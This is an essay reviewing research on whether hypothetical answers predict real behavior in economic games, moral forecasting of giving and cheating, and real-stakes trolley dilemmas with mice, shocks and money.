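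On balance, the wider evidence suggests no effect. Engel found no significant relationship between giving and uncertainty about whether the decision would be carried out. According to Fehr and colleagues, Clot and colleagues (2018) found that dictators with $10 gave about the same whether the experimenters paid all of them or one in ten. However, dictators who were certain to be paid $10 were more selfish than dictators with a one-in-ten chance of $100. The expected sum is the same in both cases, so people seem to have found it easier to be generous with a larger sum that they probably wouldn't get.

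### Why equal averages are not enough

If the £1 result had settled the question, and paid and unpaid dictators did give the same amount on average, researchers would be tempted to stop paying participants. Fitzgerald shows that some researchers already reason this way. By June 2025, 46 articles had cited two studies, one on risk and one on patience, that found no average difference between real and hypothetical stakes. Fifteen of those articles used the studies to justify using only hypothetical data.

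But the bias in a treatment effect can be large even when the average gap is zero. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people share less when they have earned the money than when the experimenter simply hands it to them. She assigns half of each group to each condition and gets these invented results:

| | Money handed over | Money earned | Average | Effect of earning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
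| Real stakes | 50% | 30% | 40% | −20 points |
| Hypothetical stakes | 40% | 40% | 40% | none |

The averages are identical, yet the unpaid experiment misses the effect entirely. In Fitzgerald's formula, β₂ is the gap between hypothetical and real stakes without the treatment, and β₃ is the bias in the treatment effect. If *s* is the share of people who get the treatment, the average gap is

β₂ + *s* × β₃

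In the table, β₂ is −10, β₃ is +20 and *s* is one half, so the average gap is −10 + (20 × ½) = 0. Most studies of hypothetical bias vary only the stakes, so they provide no information about β₃.

Unpaid dictators choose equal splits more often than paid ones, which shows how this could happen in practice. Fitzgerald describes dictators who give the choice little thought when the money is imaginary and settle on half regardless of what the experimenter does. Only the attentive dictators respond to the treatment, so the average effect is smaller and can be harder to estimate precisely, even though the answers vary less.

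The £1 and £5 experiments are a real example if the larger sum is considered the treatment. Giving was about 11 points lower at £5 than at £1 among people who were certain to be paid, but only about 1 point lower in the unpaid groups. A researcher who had found no bias at £1 and then used imaginary money to study the effect of stakes would have concluded that stakes hardly matter. However, people were not randomly assigned to £1 or £5.

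Real and imaginary stakes can also lead to different conclusions about how groups of people differ. Janas and colleagues measured lying, willingness to compete and skill at solving visual puzzles, and on each they compared men with women, rich with poor, graduates with non-graduates and old with young. The conclusions differed in 6 of these 12 comparisons. Sample size may explain some of the disagreement, because the paid group had 2,000 people and the unpaid group 1,000, and differences are harder to detect in a smaller sample.

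*Comparing Real and Hypothetical Incentives in Giving and Money Burning Experiments* (Masclet and Rebière, 2023) provides evidence on the other side. Participants could give money to others or pay to destroy other people's money. The amounts differed between real and hypothetical stakes, but changing the price of a decision or people's starting money moved behavior in much the same direction under both. Masclet and Rebière describe hypothetical incentives as a diluted version of real ones.

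In *How do monetary incentives affect the measurement of social preferences?*, Fehr, Senn and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a general population sample. Participants chose how to divide money with a stranger, and could sometimes pay to make the stranger poorer. Real payment hardly changed the most common choices or the mix of types, such as selfish people and people who dislike inequality. But when the researchers fitted a formula to each person's choices, the estimates of how strongly people cared about others' payoffs were too high and less precise when the choices were unpaid.

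So Gneezy's suspicion that real money changes the size of an effect more often than its direction holds up fairly well. This is less reassuring for anyone who wants to measure a switching price, because a switching price is a size. The change in size can also be large, since the effect of stakes almost disappeared when the money was imaginary.

Fitzgerald advises keeping real stakes but letting researchers save money by paying only some participants or carrying out only some choices. This advice is hard to reconcile with the £5 experiment, where people with one chance in ten of being paid behaved like people with none. He acknowledges that most studies of partial payment have the same gap as the rest of the literature, because they compare averages and vary no other treatment.

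### Saying you would cooperate, then being paid not to

These dictator experiments all compared separate groups, so they provide little evidence about predictive validity. *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation* (Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia, 2026) tested it with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players earn the most in total if both cooperate, but each can earn more by not cooperating when the other does.

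At least a week before coming to a laboratory in Verona, students filled in an online survey about two people with €10 each. Each person could keep the money or send it to the other, who would receive 2.5 times the amount. The students said what they would do if the other person sent the money and what they would do if the other person kept it. In the laboratory they played a game with the same structure for real money, with different sums and a different presentation so that they would not just repeat their survey answers. The researchers could match both sets of answers for 259 students.

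Most participants were conditional cooperators, who cooperate if the other person does and not otherwise. They made up 83% of participants in the survey and 78% in the laboratory. The share of free riders, who never cooperate, was higher in the laboratory (19%) than in the survey (8%), while the share who would cooperate even with someone who didn't was lower (2%, compared with 8%).

The researchers also tried to predict conditional cooperation from personality, trust, altruism, views about what is appropriate and many other measures. The hypothetical game predicted it best, but only weakly, and most of the other measures predicted it little or not at all. Although 72% of students were the same type in the survey and in the laboratory, 66% would have matched by chance, because nearly everyone was a conditional cooperator. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.18, on a scale where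 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between being a conditional cooperator in the survey and being one in the laboratory was 0.22.

The predictions were worst for free-riders, the people one would most want to identify. Of the 48 students who free-rode for real money, 34 had described themselves as conditional cooperators and only 8 had said they would free-ride. Of the 20 students who had said they would free-ride, 11 turned out to be conditional cooperators.

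Some of this is ordinary inconsistency. No group played the paid game twice, so we don't know how many students would have changed type anyway. But random changes should not more than double the number of free riders. More students betrayed a cooperative partner in the laboratory than said they would in the survey, even though they gained less by it. Betrayal earned a student €4 and cost the partner €15 in the laboratory, compared with a hypothetical €10 and €25 in the survey.

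An earlier comparison by Vlaev (2012), which used separate groups, found a difference in the same direction. The review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) reports that people in that study overestimated how cooperative they and others would be when there was no real interaction.

A correlation of 0.22 is far below the 0.83 implied by the small brain-scanner study of shocks. Participants in that study made 20 graded decisions in each version, whereas the Verona study sorted people into types from two yes-or-no answers and left at least a week between versions. The Verona dilemma is probably a better guide to how well a short questionnaire predicts behavior some days later.

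### From one pound to larger temptations

Someone who gives away half of £1 gives up 50p. The £5 experiment suggests that some people who would give up 50p would not give up £2.50. Researchers would like to know how people would divide £500.

Moderately raising the stakes seems to change giving only slightly. Engel's collection included stakes of up to $130, and across all the papers he found no significant relationship between the sum and the share people gave. Larger sums did reduce giving in the experiments that deliberately varied the stakes, but he called the effect very small. Larney and colleagues (2019) also found a small effect, and Fehr and colleagues (2025) found that the size of the stakes made little difference to the most common choices. The fall from 42% to 31% in the £5 experiment is therefore unusually steep.

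But giving away the same share at higher stakes does not show that people would resist a large bribe. Raising the sum in a dictator game from £1 to £100 multiplies both the dictator's gain from keeping it and the stranger's loss by 100, so under a simple weighted tradeoff the choice stays the same. A woman who values a pound for the stranger at 60p of her own keeps everything at any stake, and one who values it at £1.20 gives everything away.

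Suppose a man splits money equally with a stranger because he would otherwise feel like a cheat, and avoiding that feeling is worth £2 to him. He gives away half of £1 and half of £3, but keeps all of £10. A dictator game with £1 can show that he has a motive besides money, but it cannot show that the motive is worth more than 50p to him. To find his switching price for a particular harm, a researcher has to raise the money and keep the harm the same, as happens when a bribe is increased and as Falk and Szech did with the mouse.

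## Predicting one's own donations and cheating

People who answer a hypothetical question are predicting their own behavior, and they can be wrong even when they aren't trying to impress anybody. Social psychologists test these predictions by asking some people what they would do in a moral situation and putting other people, or sometimes the same people, in that situation. People are usually less generous than they predict, but in at least one test they were more honest than predicted.

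### Giving less than forecast

Most people think they are kinder than the average person. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, investigated whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of everyone else. In one experiment, Cornell students predicted how much of their $5 participation fee they would give to charity. According to Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001), the students expected to give about half and thought other students would give about $1.80. Students who actually had the chance to donate gave $1.53 on average. Their donations totaled $19.89, so that average is based on only 13 people.

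Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, reports the same pattern in other situations:

| | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for others | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the $5 fee given to charity | about 49% | 36% | 31% |
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

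People overestimated themselves by 18 to 40 percentage points and others by 3 to 13. (In the voting study, the forecasts about others came from students who had read a few facts about the person, such as how interested they were in the election.)

People can also be wrong about which circumstances will affect their choices. In another of Epley and Dunning's experiments, students chose between a long, tiresome task and an easier one, and the task they didn't choose went to either another student or a 10-year-old girl. Many predicted that they would take the long task, particularly if the girl would otherwise have to do it. Most of those who faced the real choice took the easier one, and they were just as likely to do so when the other person was the girl.

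One study compared students' predictions with how often people helped when a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. Students put their own chance of helping at about 90%, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They predicted that other people would help 72% of the time when alone and 50% in a group. The actual rates were 50% and 23%. The students therefore overestimated how often others would help by more than 20 points. They were nearly right about how much being in a group would reduce helping, but they expected no such effect on themselves.

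Dunning calls this "misguided exceptionalism". In his view, people understand that circumstances influence how others act but think that their own conduct follows from their character and intentions. The error may depend on culture. Children at a summer school on Mallorca forecast how many candies they would give away, and a week later the researchers asked them to donate. Children from Britain and other individualist countries gave far fewer than they had forecast, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave about as many as they had forecast.

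Some students, though, may have knowingly overstated what they would give. A student who expects to give $1 may write down $2.50 because it sounds better. She has no such reason to overstate what other students would give, which could be why predictions about others are more accurate. The figures in the table do not distinguish exaggeration from honest error.

Even badly inflated forecasts can predict behavior to some degree. In one of the voting studies, the correlation between people's forecasts and whether they voted was 0.51. But a stranger who knew five facts about the person predicted almost as well (0.48), so people seem to have had little private knowledge that improved their forecasts.

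### Cheating less than forecast

Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011), in *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, found an error in the other direction. They randomly assigned 67 students in Toronto to one of three groups:

1. The first group solved 15 tedious arithmetic problems and earned $5 for getting at least 10 right. The experimenters told them that a software glitch would show the answer whenever they pressed the space bar, and that nobody could tell whether they had pressed it.
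2. The second group saw the same problems one at a time. They did not solve them, but said for each whether they would reveal the answer in that situation.
3. A control group solved the problems with no way to cheat.

Forecasters predicted that they would cheat on an average of 4.82 problems, while participants who could actually cheat did so on 0.96. This difference is large, about one standard deviation, and was almost the same size in a pilot study where people made a single forecast for the whole test. A desire to look good can't easily explain it, since people look worse when they predict that they will cheat.

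All the students wore sensors on their skin and chest, which kept recording after the experimenters said they had stopped. The hearts of students who could cheat beat more forcefully than at rest, as shown by the delay between the heart's electrical signal and the ejection of blood, which shortened by 9.5 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 in each of the other two groups. Their heart rate also varied more with their breathing than at rest, while it varied less in the other two groups. They had more brief bursts of sweating than the forecasters, but not significantly more than the control group, so doing the arithmetic may account for some of the sweating.

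Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould conclude that real temptation arouses emotions that keep people honest, and that people predicting their own behavior do not feel these emotions strongly enough to account for them. This is an example of the hot-cold empathy gap, the difficulty calm people have in predicting how emotion will affect their behavior.

The evidence that arousal made students honest is weaker than the evidence that students differed in arousal. Across both groups, people with more bursts of sweating cheated less or forecast less cheating (a correlation of −0.59). But the forecasters were calmer and predicted more cheating than the other group did, so a correlation would appear even if arousal had no effect on anyone. After allowing for group, neither sweating nor the breathing measure was significantly related to cheating at the 5% level. Together, the two measures accounted for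 a significant part of the gap between the groups, but the estimate of that part ranges from about half a problem to 12 problems.

*Errors in Moral Forecasting* (Teper, Tullett and colleagues, 2015) tested the explanation more directly by changing how forecasters perceived their own arousal. Forecasters who received false feedback that they were highly aroused gave forecasts closer to how people actually behaved. Those led to attribute their arousal to something unrelated predicted more cheating. In a third study, people who were generally more aware of their emotions predicted less cheating. The first two studies are stronger evidence than the correlations because they manipulated how people interpreted their feelings. Still, someone who learns that her heart races at the thought of cheating may also take this as a hint that she shouldn't cheat.

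### What survived retesting

Urban (2024) reports in *Published in JESP* that Simen Bø and Hallgeir Sjåstad repeated the arithmetic test online with far larger samples. Forecast cheating was again much higher than actual cheating, by 0.69 standard deviations in an experiment with 1,839 Canadians and 0.72 in one with 1,381 Americans. These participants were at home without electrodes, so being wired up in a laboratory does not fully explain the original result. An intervention meant to make the forecasts more accurate had practically no effect.

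The Canadian experiment also included a "mind game", a test of lying much like the number-guessing one that Janas and colleagues used. In this game, forecasts and behavior hardly differed, and the people in Janas's study even lied more when they could win real money. So people don't generally underestimate their honesty.

One difference between the tasks is that forecasters in the arithmetic test never do the sums, so they may overlook that a person who has just worked out an answer has less need to look it up. The arithmetic test also depends on a story about a glitch, which some participants may suspect is a trap, while forecasters have nothing to fear from one. The mind game needs no such story because the evidence exists only in the participant's head. *The truth about lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of cheating experiments, found less dishonesty in experiments that deceived participants.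 This fits the explanation based on suspicion, although those experiments differ in other ways too. Either difference between the tasks could produce the gap even if forecasters made no error about emotions.

Bø and Sjåstad's participants also thought that others would cheat much more than they themselves would. *Beliefs versus Reality*, a paper by Jareef Martuza, Helge Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad, pools 31 comparisons from experiments in which people could lie anonymously for money. On average, participants' estimates of how many others would lie were 13.6 percentage points too high. Dolan (2026) reports in *New psychology research shows people consistently overestimate how much others lie* that about 30% actually cheated, while managers guessed 55%.

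This casts doubt on Epley and Dunning's conclusion that people judge others more accurately than themselves. In both kinds of study, people expect others to behave worse than they would themselves. That expectation makes their forecasts about others more accurate when they overestimate generosity, but less accurate when they overestimate cheating. The jigsaw experiment suggests that people have some insight into how circumstances affect others, but they can also get this wrong, as did most of the people FeldmanHall and colleagues surveyed about real and imagined shocks.

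### A fair coin that few people obey

People can also agree on what is fair and then not do it. Daniel Batson and colleagues studied this in a series of experiments that began with *In a Very Different Voice* (1997). Each participant divided two tasks between herself and another participant, one with positive consequences and one that was dull. In the first study, 16 of 20 women gave themselves the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral.

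When the experimenters provided a coin, 9 of the 10 women who flipped it ended up with the better task. Ten flips of a fair coin would produce at least nine favorable results only about 1% of the time. About five of the women should have lost the flip, so presumably about four of those five ignored or misreported the result.

Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, asked how people manage to feel moral after cheating on a coin flip to get the better task, and found that they avoid comparing what they did with their own standards. When participants flipped the coin in front of a mirror, which makes that comparison hard to avoid, exactly half gave themselves the better task. In *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, Batson, Thompson and Chen found no support for the idea that people cheated because they weren't thinking about social standards.

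The women who overruled the coin may have wanted only to look fair, perhaps to themselves, while keeping the better task. Or they may have sincerely meant to be fair until they lost the toss. In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, Batson and Thompson call the first "moral hypocrisy" and the second "overpowered integrity", and report evidence of both. Batson's later *Moral masquerades* (2008) reports considerable evidence of hypocrisy but little of integrity.

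Someone with overpowered integrity would be glad to let another person flip the coin and assign the tasks, while a hypocrite would rather keep control of it. But neither always puts fairness ahead of getting a pleasanter task. People who sincerely endorsed the coin gave fairness some weight, but not enough to accept even a dull task for its sake. The mirror seems to have made them willing to give up more to be fair.

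### Which feeling the forecast leaves out

If forecasts simply lacked emotion, it would be hard to say which way they should err, because people feel both the attraction of the money and the unease of doing wrong. Suppose a woman could take *m* pounds by doing something that would cause her *g* pounds' worth of unease. She takes the money if *m* is greater than *g*, so her switching price is *g*. When she only imagines the offer, she feels a fraction *a* of the money's attraction and a fraction *b* of the unease. She then forecasts that she will take the money if *a* × *m* is greater than *b* × *g*, which makes her forecast price

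(*b*/*a*) × *g*

If her true price is £10, her forecast depends on which feeling she imagines less well:

| Attraction she imagines (*a*) | Unease she imagines (*b*) | Forecast price | Her mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | £16 | takes offers of £10 to £16 that she expected to refuse |
| 50% | 50% | £10 | none |
| 80% | 40% | £5 | refuses offers of £5 to £10 that she expected to take |
| 0% | 80% | none | expects to refuse any sum, but takes anything above £10 |

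Epley and Dunning's donors would belong in the first row and the students who took the arithmetic test in the third. In the second row, her forecast is right even though she imagines only half of each feeling. In the last row, she does not feel the money's attraction at all when she imagines the offer, so she can honestly answer "never" on a questionnaire even though she would accept a real offer of £10 or more. Some people who profess absolute rules may be making forecasts of this kind rather than trying to look principled.

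The values of *a* and *b* can be chosen afterwards to fit any result, but the heart measurements in Toronto offer a hint about both. Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould chose the force of the heartbeat as a sign of being drawn towards something, such as the money, and the breathing measure as a sign of social engagement. Both were higher in students who could really cheat than in forecasters, so the forecasters probably missed some of each feeling. But nobody can convert the measurements from milliseconds into pounds to find out which feeling they missed more of. The researchers suggest only that in studies where people overestimate their own virtue, the missing emotions may be ones that undermine moral behavior.

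People can also overestimate their future emotions, as participants did in *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, a study of how people divide money. Those who overestimated more were less generous when they imagined a positive event and more generous when they imagined a negative one. People do expect to feel guilty. In experiments described in Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?*, they believed they would feel worse than others after acting unethically.

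The difference between failing to do good and doing wrong explains only some of these results. People may underestimate the attraction of money when they merely fail to do good, and underestimate their unease when they have to do something wrong, which would fit the daffodils and the arithmetic test. But lying in the mind game is also wrong, and the forecasts there were about right. Betraying a cooperative partner is wrong too, yet the Verona students did it more often than they had said they would. Dunning advises people to forecast their own behavior by asking what others would do in their place. That would have improved the forecasts of donations but made the forecasts of cheating on the arithmetic test even worse.

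## Dilemmas in which the chooser gains nothing

In the experiments on shocks, donations and cheating, the moral option always required the chooser to give something up. When people behaved worse than they had said they would, the obvious explanation was that real money is more tempting than hypothetical money. Psychologists can test this with dilemmas in which the chooser gains nothing either way. If real and hypothetical choices still differ, the temptation of money cannot be the whole explanation.

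The best-known dilemma of this kind is the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot proposed in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, would pull the lever. A deontologist may think it wrong to cause the one death even to prevent five. Psychologists have used such dilemmas for decades to study moral thinking, but almost all the answers they collected were hypothetical.

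### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, replaced the people with mice and the trolley with an electric shock. First, 208 students in Ghent filled in an online questionnaire with ten trolley-style dilemmas, rating from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one to save several. One to two weeks later, the researchers invited them to a laboratory one at a time. Fifteen did not come and one left on seeing the setup, so 192 made the decision:

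1. The experimenter told the student that they would make a real ethical decision, that the study was not about obedience, and that they could quit at any point and still get their course credit.
2. In the laboratory, the student saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse.
3. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse.
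4. The experimenter started the timer and stayed in the background.

The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students from the same pool rated the ten dilemmas, then read a description of the cages and said whether they would press the button.

On paper, 34% said they would do nothing, but only 16% did nothing in the laboratory. This 18-percentage-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.017), with a plausible range of about 7 to 29 points. No student could earn anything by pressing or not pressing, so greed did not cause the difference.

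A student with an absolute rule against causing pain would do nothing, however many mice were in the other cage. About a third of the students said they would do nothing when the mice were imaginary, and about a sixth did nothing when the mice were in front of them. The sixth is an upper bound on the share of students with such a rule, since someone who did nothing to spare five mice might have pressed the button to spare 50.

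### Why more people pressed the real button

In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) doubt that the students believed the shocks were real, because Milgram's fake ones are so famous. The worry is reasonable, since students afterwards estimated, on average, a 55% chance that no shock would come, although only 12 said they had been certain of it. Bostyn and Roets (2019) point out in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, that leaving out the most skeptical students did not change the results.

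Doubt that the shock was real also doesn't explain well why more people pressed. A student who dislikes pressing the button in itself should be less willing to press if she thinks the shock may be fake, because pressing probably does less good but feels just as bad. If she cares only about the mice, her choice should stay the same, because doubt makes both cages matter less in the same proportion. Some skeptics may have pressed out of curiosity, but there is no sign that they drove the result.

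Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may use hypothetical answers to signal virtue, since "I would never hurt a mouse" sounds good. But an experimenter was in the room during the laboratory study, which should have made students care more about how they looked. Image concerns explain the gap only if refusing looks better in a hypothetical answer but saving five mice looks better in person, which nobody measured.

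Emotion is another possible explanation. The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory holds that people refuse to sacrifice someone when emotional alarm at causing harm outweighs a simple count of the victims. The students with real mice were upset, with an average discomfort of 5.3 out of 7, so Bostyn and colleagues argue that the theory wrongly implies more refusals in the laboratory. That conclusion seems hasty, because five frightened animals can also arouse pity, and a person who only reads about them may underestimate that pity more than the unpleasantness of pressing a button.

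Vividness could have this effect even without real stakes. Bostyn and colleagues cite experiments in which people sacrificed one person to save several more often in virtual reality than in written versions of the same dilemmas, although no one was harmed in either. In the £20 experiment, too, most of the gap was between two imaginary versions, one more detailed than the other.

The design may also have contributed. The students who read about the mice had just rated ten other sacrifices, many of them more gruesome than pressing a button, while the students in the laboratory had done so at least a week earlier. Someone who has just called several sacrifices inappropriate may say no to the next one to be consistent. The researchers also don't report randomly assigning students to the two versions.

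### What the ten dilemmas predicted

Besides comparing averages, Bostyn and colleagues examined whether students who approved of sacrifice in the ten dilemmas were more likely to press the button.

Among the students who only read about the mice, each extra point of approval multiplied the odds of saying they would press by 2.14, a statistically significant effect. For someone with an average probability of pressing, this is a rise from 66% to 81%. In the laboratory, each point multiplied the odds of pressing by 1.35, a rise from 84% to 88% that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Measures of empathy, psychopathy and enjoyment of hard thinking did not predict who pressed the real button either, though the last two correlated with approval of sacrifice on the questionnaire. Bostyn and colleagues conclude that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior".

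The ratings did predict how students felt about their decision. Those who approved of sacrifice doubted their choice less and felt less uncomfortable about it. If they pressed the button, they did so sooner.

Four groups of critics responded. *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior* (Evans and Brandt, 2019) tested whether 2.14 and 1.35 were different from each other, which nobody had done, and found no significant difference (p = 0.32). Two results can be compatible even when only one is significant. The plausible range for the laboratory figure, 1.35, runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, so the link could have been as strong in the laboratory as on paper, or there could have been none.

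Bostyn and Roets accept that their study was too small for this comparison, but they maintain that the laboratory group alone was large enough to be informative, with at least a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one on paper. Their published odds ratio and test statistic suggest a chance closer to 55%. The chance is lower because only about 31 of the 192 students did nothing, and even a large sample contains little information about who chooses differently when nearly everyone makes the same choice.

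Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, re-analyzed the data using the difference between each student's ratings of the two options in each dilemma, sacrifice and refusal. They reasoned that people choose between two options by comparing them. The difference in ratings predicted the real choices somewhat better, with each point multiplying the odds by 1.56 (p = 0.077). Bostyn and Roets object that approval of sacrifice and approval of refusal are separate attitudes, that subtracting one from the other loses information, and that approval of refusal did not predict the hypothetical choices about mice.

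Plunkett and Greene's analysis is sensible, but they chose it after the data were public, and its result is borderline. Still, it shows that the evidence against any link is weak.

They also argue that the dilemmas shouldn't be judged by how well they predict what individuals do. Most people approve of pulling a lever to save five people but disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley with his body, and researchers learn about moral thinking from this contrast within each person. They compare the dilemmas to optical illusions, which nobody criticizes for failing to measure people's eyesight. Other critics made the related point that few people ever face such a dilemma but everyone judges those who do. Bostyn and Roets largely agree with both arguments and say they never meant to proclaim the death of trolley research. But neither argument helps someone who wants to forecast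 behavior from the answers.

The ten dilemmas barely predicted a hypothetical answer that the same students gave in the same sitting, a detail that received little attention in the exchange. By Bostyn and Roets's own rough conversion, the significant link on paper corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, compared with about 0.08 in the laboratory. Because the questionnaire was so poor at predicting another questionnaire item, its failure in the laboratory is weak evidence about the effect of real stakes.

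### Meals for children in Uganda

In another set of experiments, the gap was in the opposite direction. Gold, Colman and Pulford used an animation in which participants decided which children at a Ugandan orphanage would lose a meal that a donor had set aside for them. Five children would lose a meal unless the participant clicked a switch, in which case one other child would lose a meal instead. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* adds that participants saw photos and short biographies of some of the children and knew that the real donation depended on their choices.

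These are the shares who acted to spare the five in this experiment and in the one with mice:

| | Hypothetical | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, students in Ghent | 66% | 84% |
| Meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

People were more willing to intervene for the mice when the consequences were real, but less willing to intervene for the children. Colman and colleagues therefore warn against generalizing from pain to other kinds of harm. Bostyn and Roets reply that the experiments differ in several ways. The experiment itself provided the meals, so the children ended up with more food whatever participants did. The children were also on another continent and would miss the meal only weeks later, while the mice were in the room.

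These differences may well matter, but nobody has varied them one at a time. Until someone does, it is unsafe to assume that people are generally more consequentialist in real choices than in hypothetical ones. The chooser gained nothing in either experiment, yet the gap went in opposite directions, so a researcher could not correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to every hypothetical answer.

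Moral judgments can also differ from actions. In a later version, participants could save the five either by clicking a switch or by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat, like the man on the footbridge. More people called the action permissible with the switch than with the photo, but the share who took it did not differ significantly. Judgments of rightness were still related to what people did. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014), the victims were quiz participants who could lose their winnings, and people's moral judgments differed between hypothetical decisions and ones that someone was really making.

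### Averages and rankings

An example with four people shows that the two questions in the argument about the mice can have different answers. Suppose each person has a threshold, the smallest number of mice they would shock one mouse to spare. The table gives the thresholds they state on paper and two possible sets of real thresholds.

| | On paper | Real, case A | Real, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
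| Anna | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Bram | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Clara | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Daan | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Press the button for five mice | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Correlation with paper | | 1 | 0 |

In case A, everyone's real threshold is half the one they stated. The average of the stated thresholds is therefore twice the real average, and twice as many people press the button as the paper answers imply. But the answers still rank everyone from Anna to Daan correctly, and anyone who knew about the halving could calculate each real threshold exactly.

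In case B, the average threshold and the share of people who press the button are the same as on paper, but the paper answers don't predict what each person will do. Anna said she would press and doesn't, while Daan said he wouldn't and does, so their errors cancel out.

Case A also shows how a perfect questionnaire can appear to have no predictive value. With five mice in the cage, all four people press the button, so there are no differences in their choices to predict. With two mice, Anna and Bram, who gave the two lowest thresholds on paper, would press, and Clara and Daan would not. The Ghent experiment had a milder form of this problem, since 84% of the students made the same choice. A better test would offer several choices with different numbers of mice, much as a price list varies the amount of money.

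### Two strangers or one

The Ghent researchers later ran a similar experiment with human victims and real shocks. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025) reports on 794 participants across two studies, and Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Participants first answered a series of hypothetical dilemmas, including the classic trolley problem and one about a general deciding whether to bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. Two weeks later, they entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock. The participant could let this happen or walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder to give them the shock instead.

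The three were confederates of the researchers, but the shocks were genuine. This avoids the main weakness of the mouse experiment, though participants could still have doubted that the shocks were real. It also replaces mice with people, a more ordinary kind of victim.

This time, answers to the hypothetical dilemmas did predict the real choices people made two weeks later. The abstract of *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* says that the answers "moderately predict" behavior, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". On either description, the link is too weak to forecast any one person's choice with much confidence. The paper also reports that neither physical closeness to the victims nor the victims' gender significantly affected the choices.

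After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice with the same three people. About a third switched, mostly to spread the harm more evenly. One explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before".

Counting the shocks makes their reasoning clearer:

| First choice, second choice | Shocks to the single person | Shocks to each of the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
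| Redirect, redirect | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Redirect, do nothing | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Do nothing, redirect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Do nothing, do nothing | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Someone who wanted as little pain as possible would redirect the shock both times, and someone with an absolute rule against causing harm would do nothing both times. People who switched followed neither pattern. Those who redirected the shock first and then did nothing allowed one more shock than necessary so that nobody would suffer twice. They apparently considered both the amount of pain and how fairly it was distributed.

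According to Bostyn, a participant's first choice did not help predict the second, even though two thirds of people repeated their choice. Chance alone could produce that much repetition. If 79% of participants picked the more popular option each time and the two choices were unrelated, about a third (2 × 0.79 × 0.21) would switch.

The questionnaire's modest performance looks better given that even a real choice did not help predict the next one, made a few minutes later between the same people. Participants were not simply being erratic, since many had a reason to change their minds. What happened to the victims in the first round made the second a different dilemma, and the standard trolley stories never mention any such history.

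Other participants had reasons that fit neither standard theory. Some thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other. Some did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate. Such reasons are hard to apply to a trolley story that describes outcomes only by the number of deaths, which may partly explain why answers to it are weak predictors of behavior.

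### Other people's dollars

The longest delay between hypothetical and real answers was in an online experiment about money. For *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) recruited 301 people who had answered six life-or-death trolley dilemmas for him four to five years earlier. After so long, few could have remembered their answers well enough to repeat them just to be consistent.

In the new task, the trolley threatened bags of money instead of people. Each bag was another participant's $1 bonus, while the chooser's own $1 was safe. People made 15 choices with between zero and five bags on each track. They could do nothing and lose the bags on the main track, or pull the lever and lose those on the side track. The computer would then pick one scenario at random and a group of participants, and carry out one group member's decision.

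Dickinson classified people in three ways:

- An immoral omission means leaving the lever alone when pulling it would have saved more bonuses.
- An immoral commission means pulling the lever when this saved no extra bonuses. A stricter version counts only cases where it destroyed more.
- A utilitarian saves as many bonuses as possible in all 12 scenarios where the numbers on the two tracks differ.

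People who had been consistently utilitarian with imaginary lives were 13 percentage points more likely to be so with real bonuses, a clearly significant difference after allowing for age, sex and several other characteristics. People who had committed an immoral omission years before were 18 points more likely to commit one again, but this estimate is much less certain because only about 14 of the 301 people committed one in the new task. The link for immoral commissions was weaker still, and not significant on the stricter definition.

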